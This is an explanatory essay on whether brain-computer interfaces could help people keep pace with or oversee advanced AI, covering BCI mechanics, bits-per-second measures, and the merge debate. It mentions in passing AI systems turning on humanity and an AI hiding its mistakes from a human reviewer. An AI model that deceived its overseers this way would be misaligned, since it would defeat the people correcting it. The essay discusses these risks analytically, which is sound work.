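# Can neurotechnology help people keep pace with advanced AI?

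## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, stimulates the brain, or does both. BCIs are one kind of neurotechnology, a term for tools that record or alter the nervous system. Engineers and doctors have built BCIs mostly for people who cannot move or speak. Some technologists want to connect healthy people's brains to computers so that they can keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is Elon Musk, who founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016. According to the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*, Musk reasons that continuous progress in AI threatens to make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear. Critics reply that the devices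 carry too little information, improve too slowly and do not change the brain itself.

*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that "brain-computer interface" has no consensus definition and that only some definitions include devices that stimulate the brain. The wider definition is more useful for the argument about AI because several of the proposals need signals to travel both to and from the brain.

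### How a BCI works

Brain cells, or neurons, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close enough to a neuron picks up its spikes as small jumps in voltage. Each stream of recorded or stimulated signal is a channel, and each electrode usually supplies one. An implant, or invasive BCI, has its electrodes in the brain, on its surface or in its blood vessels. A noninvasive BCI works from outside the skull, often in a cap or headband. Some noninvasive devices detect the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, EEG) or its magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, MEG), and others detect changes in blood flow and oxygen. Implants require surgery, but GAO explains that they let users control devices faster and more precisely because signals measured directly at the brain are stronger.

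*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system simple enough to follow from end to end. It was built for a 45-year-old man paralysed in all four limbs by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in a part of his brain that helps to control speech. The hardware measured the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second, or about 7.7 million readings a second in total. Software filtered out noise and reduced each electrode's signal to two figures: how often the voltage crossed a threshold that suggests a nearby spike, and how much power the signal held in the relevant range of frequencies.

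Every 10 milliseconds, 512 numbers reached the decoder, the software that infers from brain signals what the user intends. The decoder multiplied them by a table of weights to get two numbers, the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. It blended this new estimate with the previous one, typically giving the previous one nine tenths of the weight, so that the cursor moved smoothly. A second decoder used the same 512 numbers to estimate whether the man was trying to click. It produced a click only when at least 80% of its estimates over 70 milliseconds agreed.

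The weights came from a short training session. At first the computer moved the cursor to each target by itself while the man attempted a movement as if he were steering, such as pushing a mouse with his right hand. Every two or three seconds the software recalculated which patterns of activity went with which direction. As its estimates improved, the computer gave up control in steps. The man hit his first target without help 40 seconds after he began.

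The decoder matched patterns of activity to attempted movements, and the man chose when to attempt them, so this was not mind reading in the popular sense. Systems with more channels may expose more. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a decoder might pick up a word that a person is reading silently, considering or holding back. Such a word counts as something the person said only if they select, recognise and authorise it. Jiang therefore separates three quantities that people often lump together as "bandwidth": how much signal the hardware can record or stimulate, how much of that signal software can tell apart, and how much a person can express or take in. The ALS patient's system, for example, reduced millions of voltage readings a second to a moving pointer and an occasional click. Calling an implant "high-bandwidth" means little without specifying which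 of these quantities is high.

### Reading, writing, restoring and augmenting

The cursor system only reads, which means it records brain activity. Writing means changing brain activity by stimulation, and it is far more common in medicine than reading, though for narrow purposes. More than 200,000 people worldwide have received implants that send electrical signals into the brain, for example to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, according to GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026). As of September 2024, fewer than 70 people, all in clinical trials, had used an implant that measures and decodes their intentions.

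Despite these figures, writing information into the brain is not necessarily easier than reading it out. A device can calm a tremor by disrupting or steadying a faulty rhythm, without conveying a sentence or a fact. Some experimental devices do convey simple content, though far less than loading a skill would require. Jiang cites work in which stimulation gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch, which improved control of the arm.

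Restoration gives back a lost ability, and augmentation raises an ability above what a healthy person has. The same device can do either. An implant that uses an AI language model for hands-free typing could help someone with paralysis, and GAO observes that it could also let someone without paralysis work faster. So far, surgical risk has limited implants to restoration. As of December 2024, trials of implanted BCIs were limited to people with severe disabilities, and the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any implant for sale as a BCI.

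Erler and Müller define enhancement a little differently, as anything that improves a person's functioning beyond the normal or adds a capability normal people lack. On this view, a paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought has received a "therapeutic enhancement", since healthy people cannot do that either. The label is defensible but not much use for the question of AI, because if a healthy person can do the same job faster with a mouse, the implant only frees their hands.

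Erler and Müller's other distinction, between tools and enhancements, matters more here. They reserve "enhancement" for things that alter the person's own functioning. They call a calculator a tool, since it gives the right answer to a long multiplication without making its owner better at mathematics. A BCI that sends questions to an AI and returns the answers might also be only a tool, though a very convenient one.

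### What "keeping pace" can mean

*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for BCIs published in October, describes current AI systems as able to write, program, reason and plan, and as increasingly acting on their users' behalf. This breadth is new. Earlier programs that surpassed people could only play games. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi. Current systems cover much of what people do at a keyboard, and as agents they can both advise on a task and carry it out. Pugnet writes that people are still in the loop but that their presence is fading.

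Keeping pace with such systems could mean exchanging information as fast as they do. Musk has often argued in these terms. In the 2024 interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he hoped that Neuralink's devices would go from a handful of bits per second to hundreds, then thousands, and perhaps to a million within five years. His hope rests on the idea that people think faster than they can type.

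Keeping pace could also mean thinking as well as AI does. Erler and Müller quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. To keep pace with that, people would need better memory, reasoning and judgment. A faster connection would not by itself supply any of these, just as being able to move the pieces instantly would not help a chess beginner beat a master.

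Or it could mean staying able to oversee AI: setting its aims, checking its work, and correcting or stopping it when necessary. Pugnet describes a "bandwidth problem" in which AI grows more capable but people's ability to direct, understand and govern it does not keep up, while they try to steer it through keyboards, screens and clicks. But the term conflates oversight with speed of communication, and one can improve without the other. An order to stop is a single yes-or-no choice that an ordinary switch can transmit. The hard part is knowing when to give it. If a person cannot follow an AI's plan, a faster link only delivers more of it. However, an overseer does not always have to match the AI's abilities, since checking finished work is often easier than producing it.

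So evidence about one of these aims does not settle whether neurotechnology can achieve the others. A device could let its user write faster than any typist without improving their judgment. A drug or stimulator that sharpened attention might help someone check an AI's work but not communicate faster.

### Three jobs for a BCI

Proposals for using BCIs in response to AI have three different aims. The simplest is to enhance people's memory, attention or reasoning so that they can do more themselves. A BCI can do this directly or indirectly. Erler and Müller give the example of one that stimulates the brain to improve focus, and another that alerts its user whenever attention drifts. The second kind already exists. The company BrainCo designed an EEG headband that reports pupils' attention to their teachers, and some Chinese schools have tried it, though critics have questioned whether it does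 what the company claims.

A more ambitious job is the merge, in which a person and an AI become so closely coupled that the AI works as part of the person. The journalist Vance explains in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, that Silicon Valley uses the phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as having AI fused into his brain. This overstates what the device does, because the AI stays outside his brain. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The implant reads his intentions and sends them wirelessly to a computer, which lets him move a cursor, play games and browse the web.

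The remaining job is to supply data that helps align AI, which means making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Developers now teach systems about these wishes largely through what people write and how they rate answers. A rating carries little information, and a recording of the rater's brain might add signs of doubt, surprise or distaste that the rater never typed, if a decoder could tell these states apart and identify what caused them. Pugnet wants AI to learn human intents and values directly from such signals, and also proposes using the brain as a blueprint for designing aligned AI.

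The data proposal needs less demanding hardware than a merge would, because it only involves reading from the brain, and a noninvasive device might be enough. According to Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body created by the US Congress, has warned that falling behind China in BCIs could affect the ability to train the next generation of AI models. Neural data, meaning recordings of a person's nervous system and whatever others infer from them, might well make AI more capable, and therefore harder to keep up with, but would not necessarily make it better aligned.

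### Bits, selections and clicks

Arguments about BCIs rely heavily on figures in bits per second. A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Settling a choice among eight takes three bits, because halving eight options three times leaves one. In general, a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. A BCI's information rate is how much its output reduces uncertainty about the user's choice each second.

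Real devices make mistakes, and a mistaken selection removes less uncertainty. The standard correction goes back to work by Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues around the turn of the century. If there are N options and the device picks the intended one with probability P, then

bits per selection = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect device would convey. The other two terms are never positive. Together they subtract the remaining uncertainty about whether the device's selection was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other N − 1 options the user meant.

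For a keyboard with 40 targets, 90% accuracy and one selection per second, the first term is log₂ 40, or 5.32, the second is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or −0.14, and the third is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/39), or −0.86. The total is 4.32 bits per selection, or about 4.3 bits per second. A device that picked at random would be right one time in 40, and the formula would give zero. The rate also depends on how long each selection takes. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies the formula to a system with ten targets and four seconds per selection, for which the maximum is 0.83 bits per second even with no errors.

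*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) explains that Wolpaw's formula assumes every option is equally likely and errors fall evenly on all the wrong options. In language, the options are not equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that an advanced typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second, which would be 49 bits per second if 30 keys were equally likely. The true figure is far lower because letters are often predictable from those before them, as a "u" is after a "q". In cursor control, errors do not fall evenly on the wrong options. In the trial by Singer-Clark and colleagues, 107 of 111 clicks that missed the target landed less than half a grid cell away from it. A near miss shows roughly where the user was aiming, so the formula underestimates how much information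 such a system conveys.

Differences in vocabulary size can distort comparisons between systems even more than errors do. Jayalath and colleagues imagine a user who is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. One system recognises 50 of them perfectly, while another covers all 1,000 but identifies the right one only half the time. The 50-word system is more accurate on the words it covers, 100% to 50%. But it conveys an average of only 0.28 bits per intended word, compared with 3.98 for the larger system, because 95% of the time it cannot express the word the user wants.

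For cursors, researchers avoid the problem of language with a grid task. The screen shows a grid of squares, one square lights up at random, and the user has to select it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, scored three participants in this way:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

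They subtract each error because undoing it on a keyboard would take an extra keystroke, a backspace. One of the N squares stands in for the backspace key, which is why the formula has N − 1. With eight targets and one net correct selection a second, the score is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits per second. They also left out word prediction so that the score would reflect the implant and not the software's ability to predict English.

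This score is lower than Wolpaw's, and the gap widens as accuracy falls. For 40 targets and one selection per second, the two scores compare as follows:

| Accuracy | Wolpaw's formula (bits per second) | Grid-task formula (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.32 | 5.29 |
| 90% | 4.32 | 4.23 |
| 70% | 2.86 | 2.11 |
| 50% | 1.68 | 0 |

At 50% accuracy, the user uses every correct selection to undo a wrong one and writes nothing. Rates computed with the two formulas are therefore comparable only if both systems are very accurate.

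Neuralink uses a version of the grid task called Webgrid. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* describes a score based on net correct targets per minute, the size of the grid and the number of types of click, and reports that trial participants have passed 10 bits per second. On a 30-by-30 grid (900 cells), each net correct selection counts for log₂ 899, or 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second is about one net correct click a second. Finer grids raise the score only slowly. A 900-cell grid has 25 times as many cells as the 36-cell grid that Pandarinath and colleagues mainly used, but each correct click counts for less than twice as many bits.

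## The case for merging people with AI

Supporters of a merge start with a point few would dispute: people already rely heavily on computers. They then argue that the link between people and computers is slow, that a much faster link would make AI part of the person, and that an AI that is part of someone is not that person's rival. Musk made this argument at length in interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay by Tim Urban on his blog Wait But Why.

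### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Musk told Urban that people are "already a cyborg". He said that one person with a laptop can outdo a skyscraper full of people with calculators, and that leaving a phone behind feels like "missing limb syndrome". In his scheme, the brain's first layer is the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and drives, and its second is the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does most of the reasoning. He calls phones and laptops a "digital tertiary layer", which sits outside the skull.

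Musk complains that the connection to this third layer "necks down to this tiny straw". Output is worse than input, since people used to type with ten fingers and now mostly use two thumbs. Speech also loses a lot of information, because the speaker has to compress a thought into words and the listener has to guess what the words stood for. Urban's example is someone who leaves a horror film with a particular impression of it and has to settle for calling it "creepy" or "intense".

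The boldest claim in the argument is that a fast enough link would unite a person with an AI. If the link is too slow, Musk said, the AI is "just going to go by itself". With a fast enough link, the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system. Urban explains the comparison by noting that hungry people say "I'm hungry", not that their limbic system is hungry. Someone whose AI had just solved a problem would likewise say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like their own indecision.

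Musk feared that separate AIs much smarter than humans might pursue goals that harm people, and he thought an AI was more likely to turn on humanity the more "other" it was. He also feared that a small group would monopolise AI. He thought a merge would address both dangers, because billions of people would each have an AI extension and would make decisions together. Without a merge, he thought people would become something like house cats, which he called "a good outcome".

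When Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than its user, Musk agreed, but replied that more bandwidth would help anyway and that the plan was "directionally correct". He also wanted the interface to arrive before superintelligence got too far ahead. In 2017, he expected people without disabilities to be able to use BCIs in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027.

The case rests mostly on the comparison with the cortex and limbic system, which is weaker than it looks. It shows that two systems with different aims can feel like one person, but not that they will agree. Wait But Why itself describes someone eating a ninth sweet in a row because their own craving overrides their cortex. An AI could feel just as much a part of its user and steer them just as badly. The cortex and limbic system also live or die together, whereas an AI in a company's data centre would outlast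 any one user. Musk's point about monopoly is stronger, since power spread among billions of people is harder to abuse. But that depends on who controls the AIs, and people could each control one through a keyboard without merging with it.

### Altman, Kurzweil and the rival species

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, worries more about rivalry than about bandwidth. In an essay also titled *The Merge*, Altman (2017) argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that people and AI should be on one team, and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

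Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He said that he had become addicted to the internet himself and found the algorithms very hard to resist. This is odd support for merging, since by his own account the software pursued the goals its makers had set. If this was the early stage of a merge, closeness to him made the software harder to resist but did not make it serve his interests.

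His language has since softened. TechRadar quotes him as writing in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with a later statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people".

The idea predates both men's versions. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Those dates would give AI a head start of about 16 years, the kind of gap Musk hoped to avoid. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser on product and vision to Subsense, a BCI start-up in Palo Alto. Like Musk with his tiny straw, he described smartphones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI, and he said the ultimate aim was to merge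 the phone with the brain, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

One argument for merging people with AI doesn't depend on seeing AI as a rival species. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that limiting AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Its author suspects that society will accept the risks of AI instead, and finds it hard to imagine people keeping a collective grasp on the world without, among other breakthroughs, the "accelerated fusion of man and machine". This makes merging a fallback if nobody restrains AI, so its appeal depends on how bad the restraints would be.

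### From speed to intent

More recent proposals focus less on how fast people can communicate and more on whether the AI understands what they mean. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which announced the company's stake in a new BCI laboratory, justifies the investment by saying that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent". It does not mention rival species or people falling behind. OpenAI still wants much higher bandwidth, but it also expects AI to work out what people intend from "limited and noisy signals", which would make up for some of the weakness of the link.

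Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 for the start-up Conduit, has described this version in the most detail. Conduit trains AI models to turn brain activity, recorded from outside the skull, into text. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the company gathered its data from thousands of people in a basement studio in San Francisco. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to their AIs mainly by thinking, and she gives three dates that she considers optimistic but highly plausible.

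In 2027 she puts on a headband and looks over a day's work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The labels on a plot confuse her and the opening paragraph annoys her, but she doesn't put either reaction into words. Every ten seconds Conduit's model turns her reactions into written requests, such as one to relabel the plot, and Codex assigns each to a subordinate agent. By 2030 AI companies train their models to take in the encoded brain activity without converting it to text, so she can pass on a mental image. Conduit has also begun work on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035 the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb", and writing to her brain has sped up her thinking so much that the benefit remains when she switches the AI off.

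Conduit reports that its predictions improve steadily as it adds data, but Bashkansky does not think they need to be perfect. She compares a decoded thought to a GPS signal in a city, which is too noisy to locate the driver on its own but good enough when combined with a map and a planned route. In her comparison, the language model and the context serve as the map and the route.

The arithmetic supports her argument, at least for routine requests. Suppose the AI can tell from context that someone looking at a plot wants one of eight equally likely changes. Choosing one takes three bits, which a link running at 0.3 bits per second could send in ten seconds. The user could produce a full written instruction over such a slow link because the language model would supply nearly all the words.

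By the same arithmetic, the method would fail on requests the model rates as unlikely. If the model gives a request a probability of one in 1,000, the system needs about ten bits to identify it, and with a weaker signal it will tend to choose a more likely request instead. A navigation app makes the same mistake when a driver turns into a field and the app shows the car on the nearest road. This is a serious weakness for anyone supervising an AI, because the most important instruction may be the one the AI rates least likely.

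Merging with AI also raises the issue of consent. While Bashkansky's future self makes coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and Codex updates a plot for it. She finds this magical, but she never asked for it. Musk assured Urban that nothing would leave a person's head unless they willed it. By Jiang's test, the update was the AI's idea because she had not authorised it.

### Three bottlenecks

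The company e184 divides the problem into communication, context and internal processing. It agrees with Musk about communication. It estimates that people exchange information with each other and with machines at roughly 1 to 50 bits per second, depending on the method, while an internet connection carries hundreds of millions.

e184's point about context is closer to Bashkansky's. In its example, a jet pilot who wants the plane to "follow that target" should not have to order "turn left, then accelerate". An AI should likewise do what people intend overall, including wishes they have not consciously formed. The hope in e184 is that signals from BCIs will help train AI to do this. But the example does not quite make the case for a BCI, because a pilot could say "follow that target" aloud to any machine capable of obeying. Better AI would remove much of this bottleneck by itself. A brain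 signal would add something only where people cannot easily say what they want, as in e184's other example of someone who designs a house by sending the AI a picture straight from the imagination.

Internal processing is the hardest of the three. e184 accepts an estimate that conscious thought handles about 10 bits per second, and calculates that a language model producing 100 tokens per second, at about 10 bits each, outputs 1,000 bits per second. It argues that direct mental access to such a model would therefore make conscious thought 100 times faster. This does not follow, because if a person can consciously take in only 10 bits per second, the AI does the extra thinking and the person receives the result.

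The difficulty affects e184's best argument, which is about oversight. The company fears a world in which people "simply execute ChatGPT's orders". It wants a human expert to be able to watch an AI work on cancer, notice a bad assumption as it arises and step in. The expert would have to understand the reasoning as fast as the AI produces it. The company plans to start with commands that are as natural as thinking a sentence, then tap intentions below conscious awareness, and eventually build "a kind of operating system" for human thought. It doesn't explain how the last of these would work.

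### Who has money in the outcome

Most of the people making this case stand to gain if others believe it. Musk founded Neuralink. Altman co-founded Merge Labs in what OpenAI, the company he runs, describes as "a personal capacity", and OpenAI then invested in it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI invested the most, at a valuation of $850 million, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by the jobs site Simplify. If the devices work, OpenAI will also have a new way to sell AI. Core Memory's reporter is not entirely detached either, having introduced Altman to Sumner Norman, one of the scientists who became his co-founders.

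The money funds very early research. Merge Labs wants to detect neural activity with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, and to add proteins that make the neurons easier to detect. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head. The proteins would presumably require gene therapy, but Core Memory notes that no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

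Subsense is no closer to a product. It plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use a cap with magnetic coils to make them read or stimulate neurons. The cap on display when Kurzweil joined was a non-working mock-up. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice. It hopes to treat patients first and sell to consumers later. According to Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025), the fund that led the company's earlier $17 million round belongs to one of its founders, Artem Sokolov.

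Bashkansky believes that Conduit's technology "could be worth more than a trillion dollars", according to Calcalist's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy*. The essay on three bottlenecks ends with an invitation for scientists to apply for jobs at e184, which wants to build a BCI that needs no implant. The company's posts from 2025 show that it also works on reproductive technology.

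None of this makes the argument wrong. Blania says he became convinced that people would need such a device to get much out of very capable AI, and only then looked for scientists. But one reason to discount optimistic timelines is that they attract investors and staff. Fear can also be good for business. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors anticipate a future in which people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

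### What would count as a merge

The most basic objection is that nobody has defined merging. Altman wrote that it might mean electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* replies that befriending an AI "doesn't sound like a true merge". Even Urban, a sympathetic listener, understood one night how the AI would be fully him, but the next day he was again picturing a separate thing that talked to him.

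The vagueness matters because the argument depends on using "merging" in two senses. People have "already" merged with their devices only if merging means relying on them, but for merging to stop an AI from being a rival, it has to mean that the AI shares its user's aims. More bandwidth is supposed to turn reliance into shared aims, but no one has said how much is enough, or why exchanging more data should change either one's aims. Competing firms can exchange enormous amounts of data between their data centres every second and remain competitors.

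A proper specification of a merger would cover who trains the AI and can alter it, whose decision prevails when the AI and the user disagree, and what the user can still do with the link switched off. Conduit's plan for 2027 instead describes a system that turns brain activity into text and sends the text to an AI that another company built and runs. That is a clear description of an interface, and in Erler and Müller's terms, of a tool. The claim that the AI is no longer "other" appears only in the scene set in 2035. Bashkansky says there that her thinking stays fast with the AI off, but she doesn't explain how writing to the brain would achieve this. Merge Labs has described a sensor, and e184 has described a series of stages.

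MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* comes closest to describing what would physically merge. It suggests that tiny electronic devices could in the longer term act as synthetic neurons, adding new points of computation to the brain's own networks. A person with these devices would literally have a partly electronic brain, but that would not ensure that a much more powerful AI elsewhere shared the person's aims.

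## The case that augmented people would still fall behind

A merge could work as its supporters describe and still leave people behind, if AI kept improving faster than the people connected to it. Some writers who expect this fear AI at least as much as Musk does. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They favour enhancing people for other reasons, but think any attempt to keep up with AI this way is "doomed".

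### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but they argue that nobody would have built one before the car or around the same time, even with a head start of up to twenty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a brain-computer interface (BCI) would struggle to outperform the interfaces people already use. Screens bring information from the internet to the brain, and the visual cortex absorbs written words well, so a BCI would have to load knowledge faster than reading does. It would also have to connect that knowledge in just the right way with the person's thoughts, implicit beliefs and existing skills, and they argue that scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" in which the brain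 holds these. They think keyboards, mice and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for output.

The argument that augmented people would still fall behind is strong on input but weaker on output. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates that the senses gather at least a billion bits per second while people act on about 10, so the brain already has plenty of incoming data. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people send out only a few bits per second and calls this the easier thing to improve. Building a device that speeds up output doesn't require knowing how the brain stores beliefs, as Singer-Clark and colleagues' cursor decoder shows.

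Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a perfect interface would not be enough. They imagine someone who can download experiences and control ten computers by thought, and ask what good this would do if an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. The numbers are invented, but the point holds for any contest that depends on speed and scale.

The comparison between the horse and the Model T counts more against people keeping pace with AI in ability than against their overseeing it. The Model T was faster than its driver as well as the horse, but the driver still decided where it went. People can direct a machine that outperforms them, at least when the machine has no aims of its own.

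### A fixed gain against a moving target

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav makes an argument that does not depend on how good the interface is. Niplav argues that most proposals for merging with AI amount to faster interaction between people and computers. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or study its inner workings, and a BCI would let them do the same things sooner. If it makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or twice as intelligent.

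A short formula shows how long such an advantage would last. Suppose that a person and an AI start level and that the AI's ability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d*. A device that makes the person *k* times as capable keeps them ahead until that factor reaches *k*, which happens when

t = d × log₂ k

If *d* is four months, doubling human ability extends parity by four months, and a tenfold increase extends it by about 13. Four months is only an illustrative assumption, since measured doubling times depend on what researchers choose to measure. The table shows how many months of parity each combination would add.

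| Human speed-up (k) | AI doubles every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 times | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 times | 13 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 times | 27 | 80 | 159 |

The time people would gain from a speed-up grows only with its logarithm. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up would be an extraordinary feat of engineering, but it would add only as much time as the first tenfold did. To stay level for five years with an AI whose capability doubles every four months, people would need to become about 33,000 times as capable.

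Interfaces would improve too, but this would gain people little time if the AI improved much faster. If the human speed-up doubles every *h* months, and *h* is longer than *d*, people stay level for log₂ k × dh/(h − d) months. With a tenfold start, an interface that doubles every two years and an AI that doubles every four months, people stay level for 16 months instead of 13. They stay level indefinitely only if the interface improves at least as fast as the AI.

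The device could also speed up AI development. niplav sees no reason to expect that people working on safety would get BCIs before people working on more powerful AI. If those building more powerful AI used BCIs to cut its doubling time from four months to three, making people ten times faster would gain them ten months.

However, the formula treats some very different things as comparable. If someone spends a fifth of their working time getting information into and out of a computer and the rest thinking, a link ten times as fast makes them only about 1.2 times as fast overall, which delays their falling behind by about five weeks. The AI's doubling time could refer to its speed, the computing power behind it or the length of the tasks it can finish, and none of these measures how hard it is to supervise. For example, an AI that gets slightly better at hiding its mistakes might get all of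 them past a reviewer, no matter how fast the reviewer reads.

The assumption that people and AI start level is also wrong for most tasks. If an AI is already more than *k* times better at a task, the device gives people no extra time. If the AI still lags, people have longer than the formula implies. So the months in the table are not forecasts. But this does not affect niplav's basic point that a one-off gain of any size eventually falls behind something that keeps doubling.

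### When the human slows the pair

niplav argues that working with AI would let people keep up without matching its abilities, but only up to a point. While the AI is the weaker partner, it limits what the pair can do, so the pair improves whenever the AI does. Once the AI is better at most of the work, the person becomes the limit, because they think more slowly and the AI has to translate increasingly alien ideas into human concepts. The pair can still do more than the person could alone, but AI systems working without people might outcompete it.

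Suppose an AI drafts a plan in ten minutes and a person checks it in an hour. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the total falls only from 70 minutes to 61. If a BCI then makes the person ten times as fast too, the pair needs seven minutes, but an AI working alone needs one. A company that skipped the check could produce seven plans in the time its rival needed for one.

The AI researcher Carl Shulman expects cognitive enhancement to let people keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, for no more than "a few weeks or months" (*Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, 2023). AI would be improving rapidly through its own research while human brains stayed much the same, so a human-AI cyborg would soon be "basically" an AI system. Shulman also thinks the limit is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate. In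 *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant argues that a team of people and ever-better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

Experiments with ordinary interfaces give this argument some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. Combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together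 69%. The people were bad at judging when to trust the AI.

These results need some caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision-making, while the combinations did better at creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. A person who knew exactly when to defer to the AI would never do worse than it, since they could always adopt its answer. The experiments also measured the quality of the output but not the delay from waiting for the human.

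*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains how the loss can arise. In its model, a person and an AI draw on partly the same information, but the person treats the two opinions as more independent than they are and so counts some of the evidence twice. Beyond a certain level of AI ability, this mistake does more harm than the person's own knowledge does good, and the AI does better alone. With moderate overlap, the AI has to be somewhat better than the person before this happens, while with severe overlap any advantage is enough. A faster link would not correct the double counting. A BCI would help more if it gave the pair information that the AI could not get elsewhere, or improved the person's judgment about when to overrule the AI.

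Supporters of BCIs can accept much of this and still want the devices. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, the LessWrong post that Shulman was answering, describes "cyborg periods", when people working with AI beat either alone. In each field, this period comes after people beat AI and before AI alone wins. A good interface might lengthen it. Another LessWrong commenter had made a similar case for hybrids as a transitional stage, citing chess players who team up with a program. But when someone asked whether a BCI would improve such a team, a third commenter guessed that it would make little difference except in very fast games.

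### Bostrom's objections

Critics of BCIs often rely on a few pages in chapter 2 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Muehlhauser (2021), in *Musk's non-missing mood*, for instance, admires Musk's concern about AI but cites those pages as grounds for doubting that BCIs can prevent a catastrophe. niplav correctly objects that the chapter addresses a different question. Bostrom asks there whether BCIs could produce a superintelligence, and concludes that this looks unlikely, but he does not ask whether they could help people align one. Most of his reasons still bear on whether BCIs could help people keep pace with AI.

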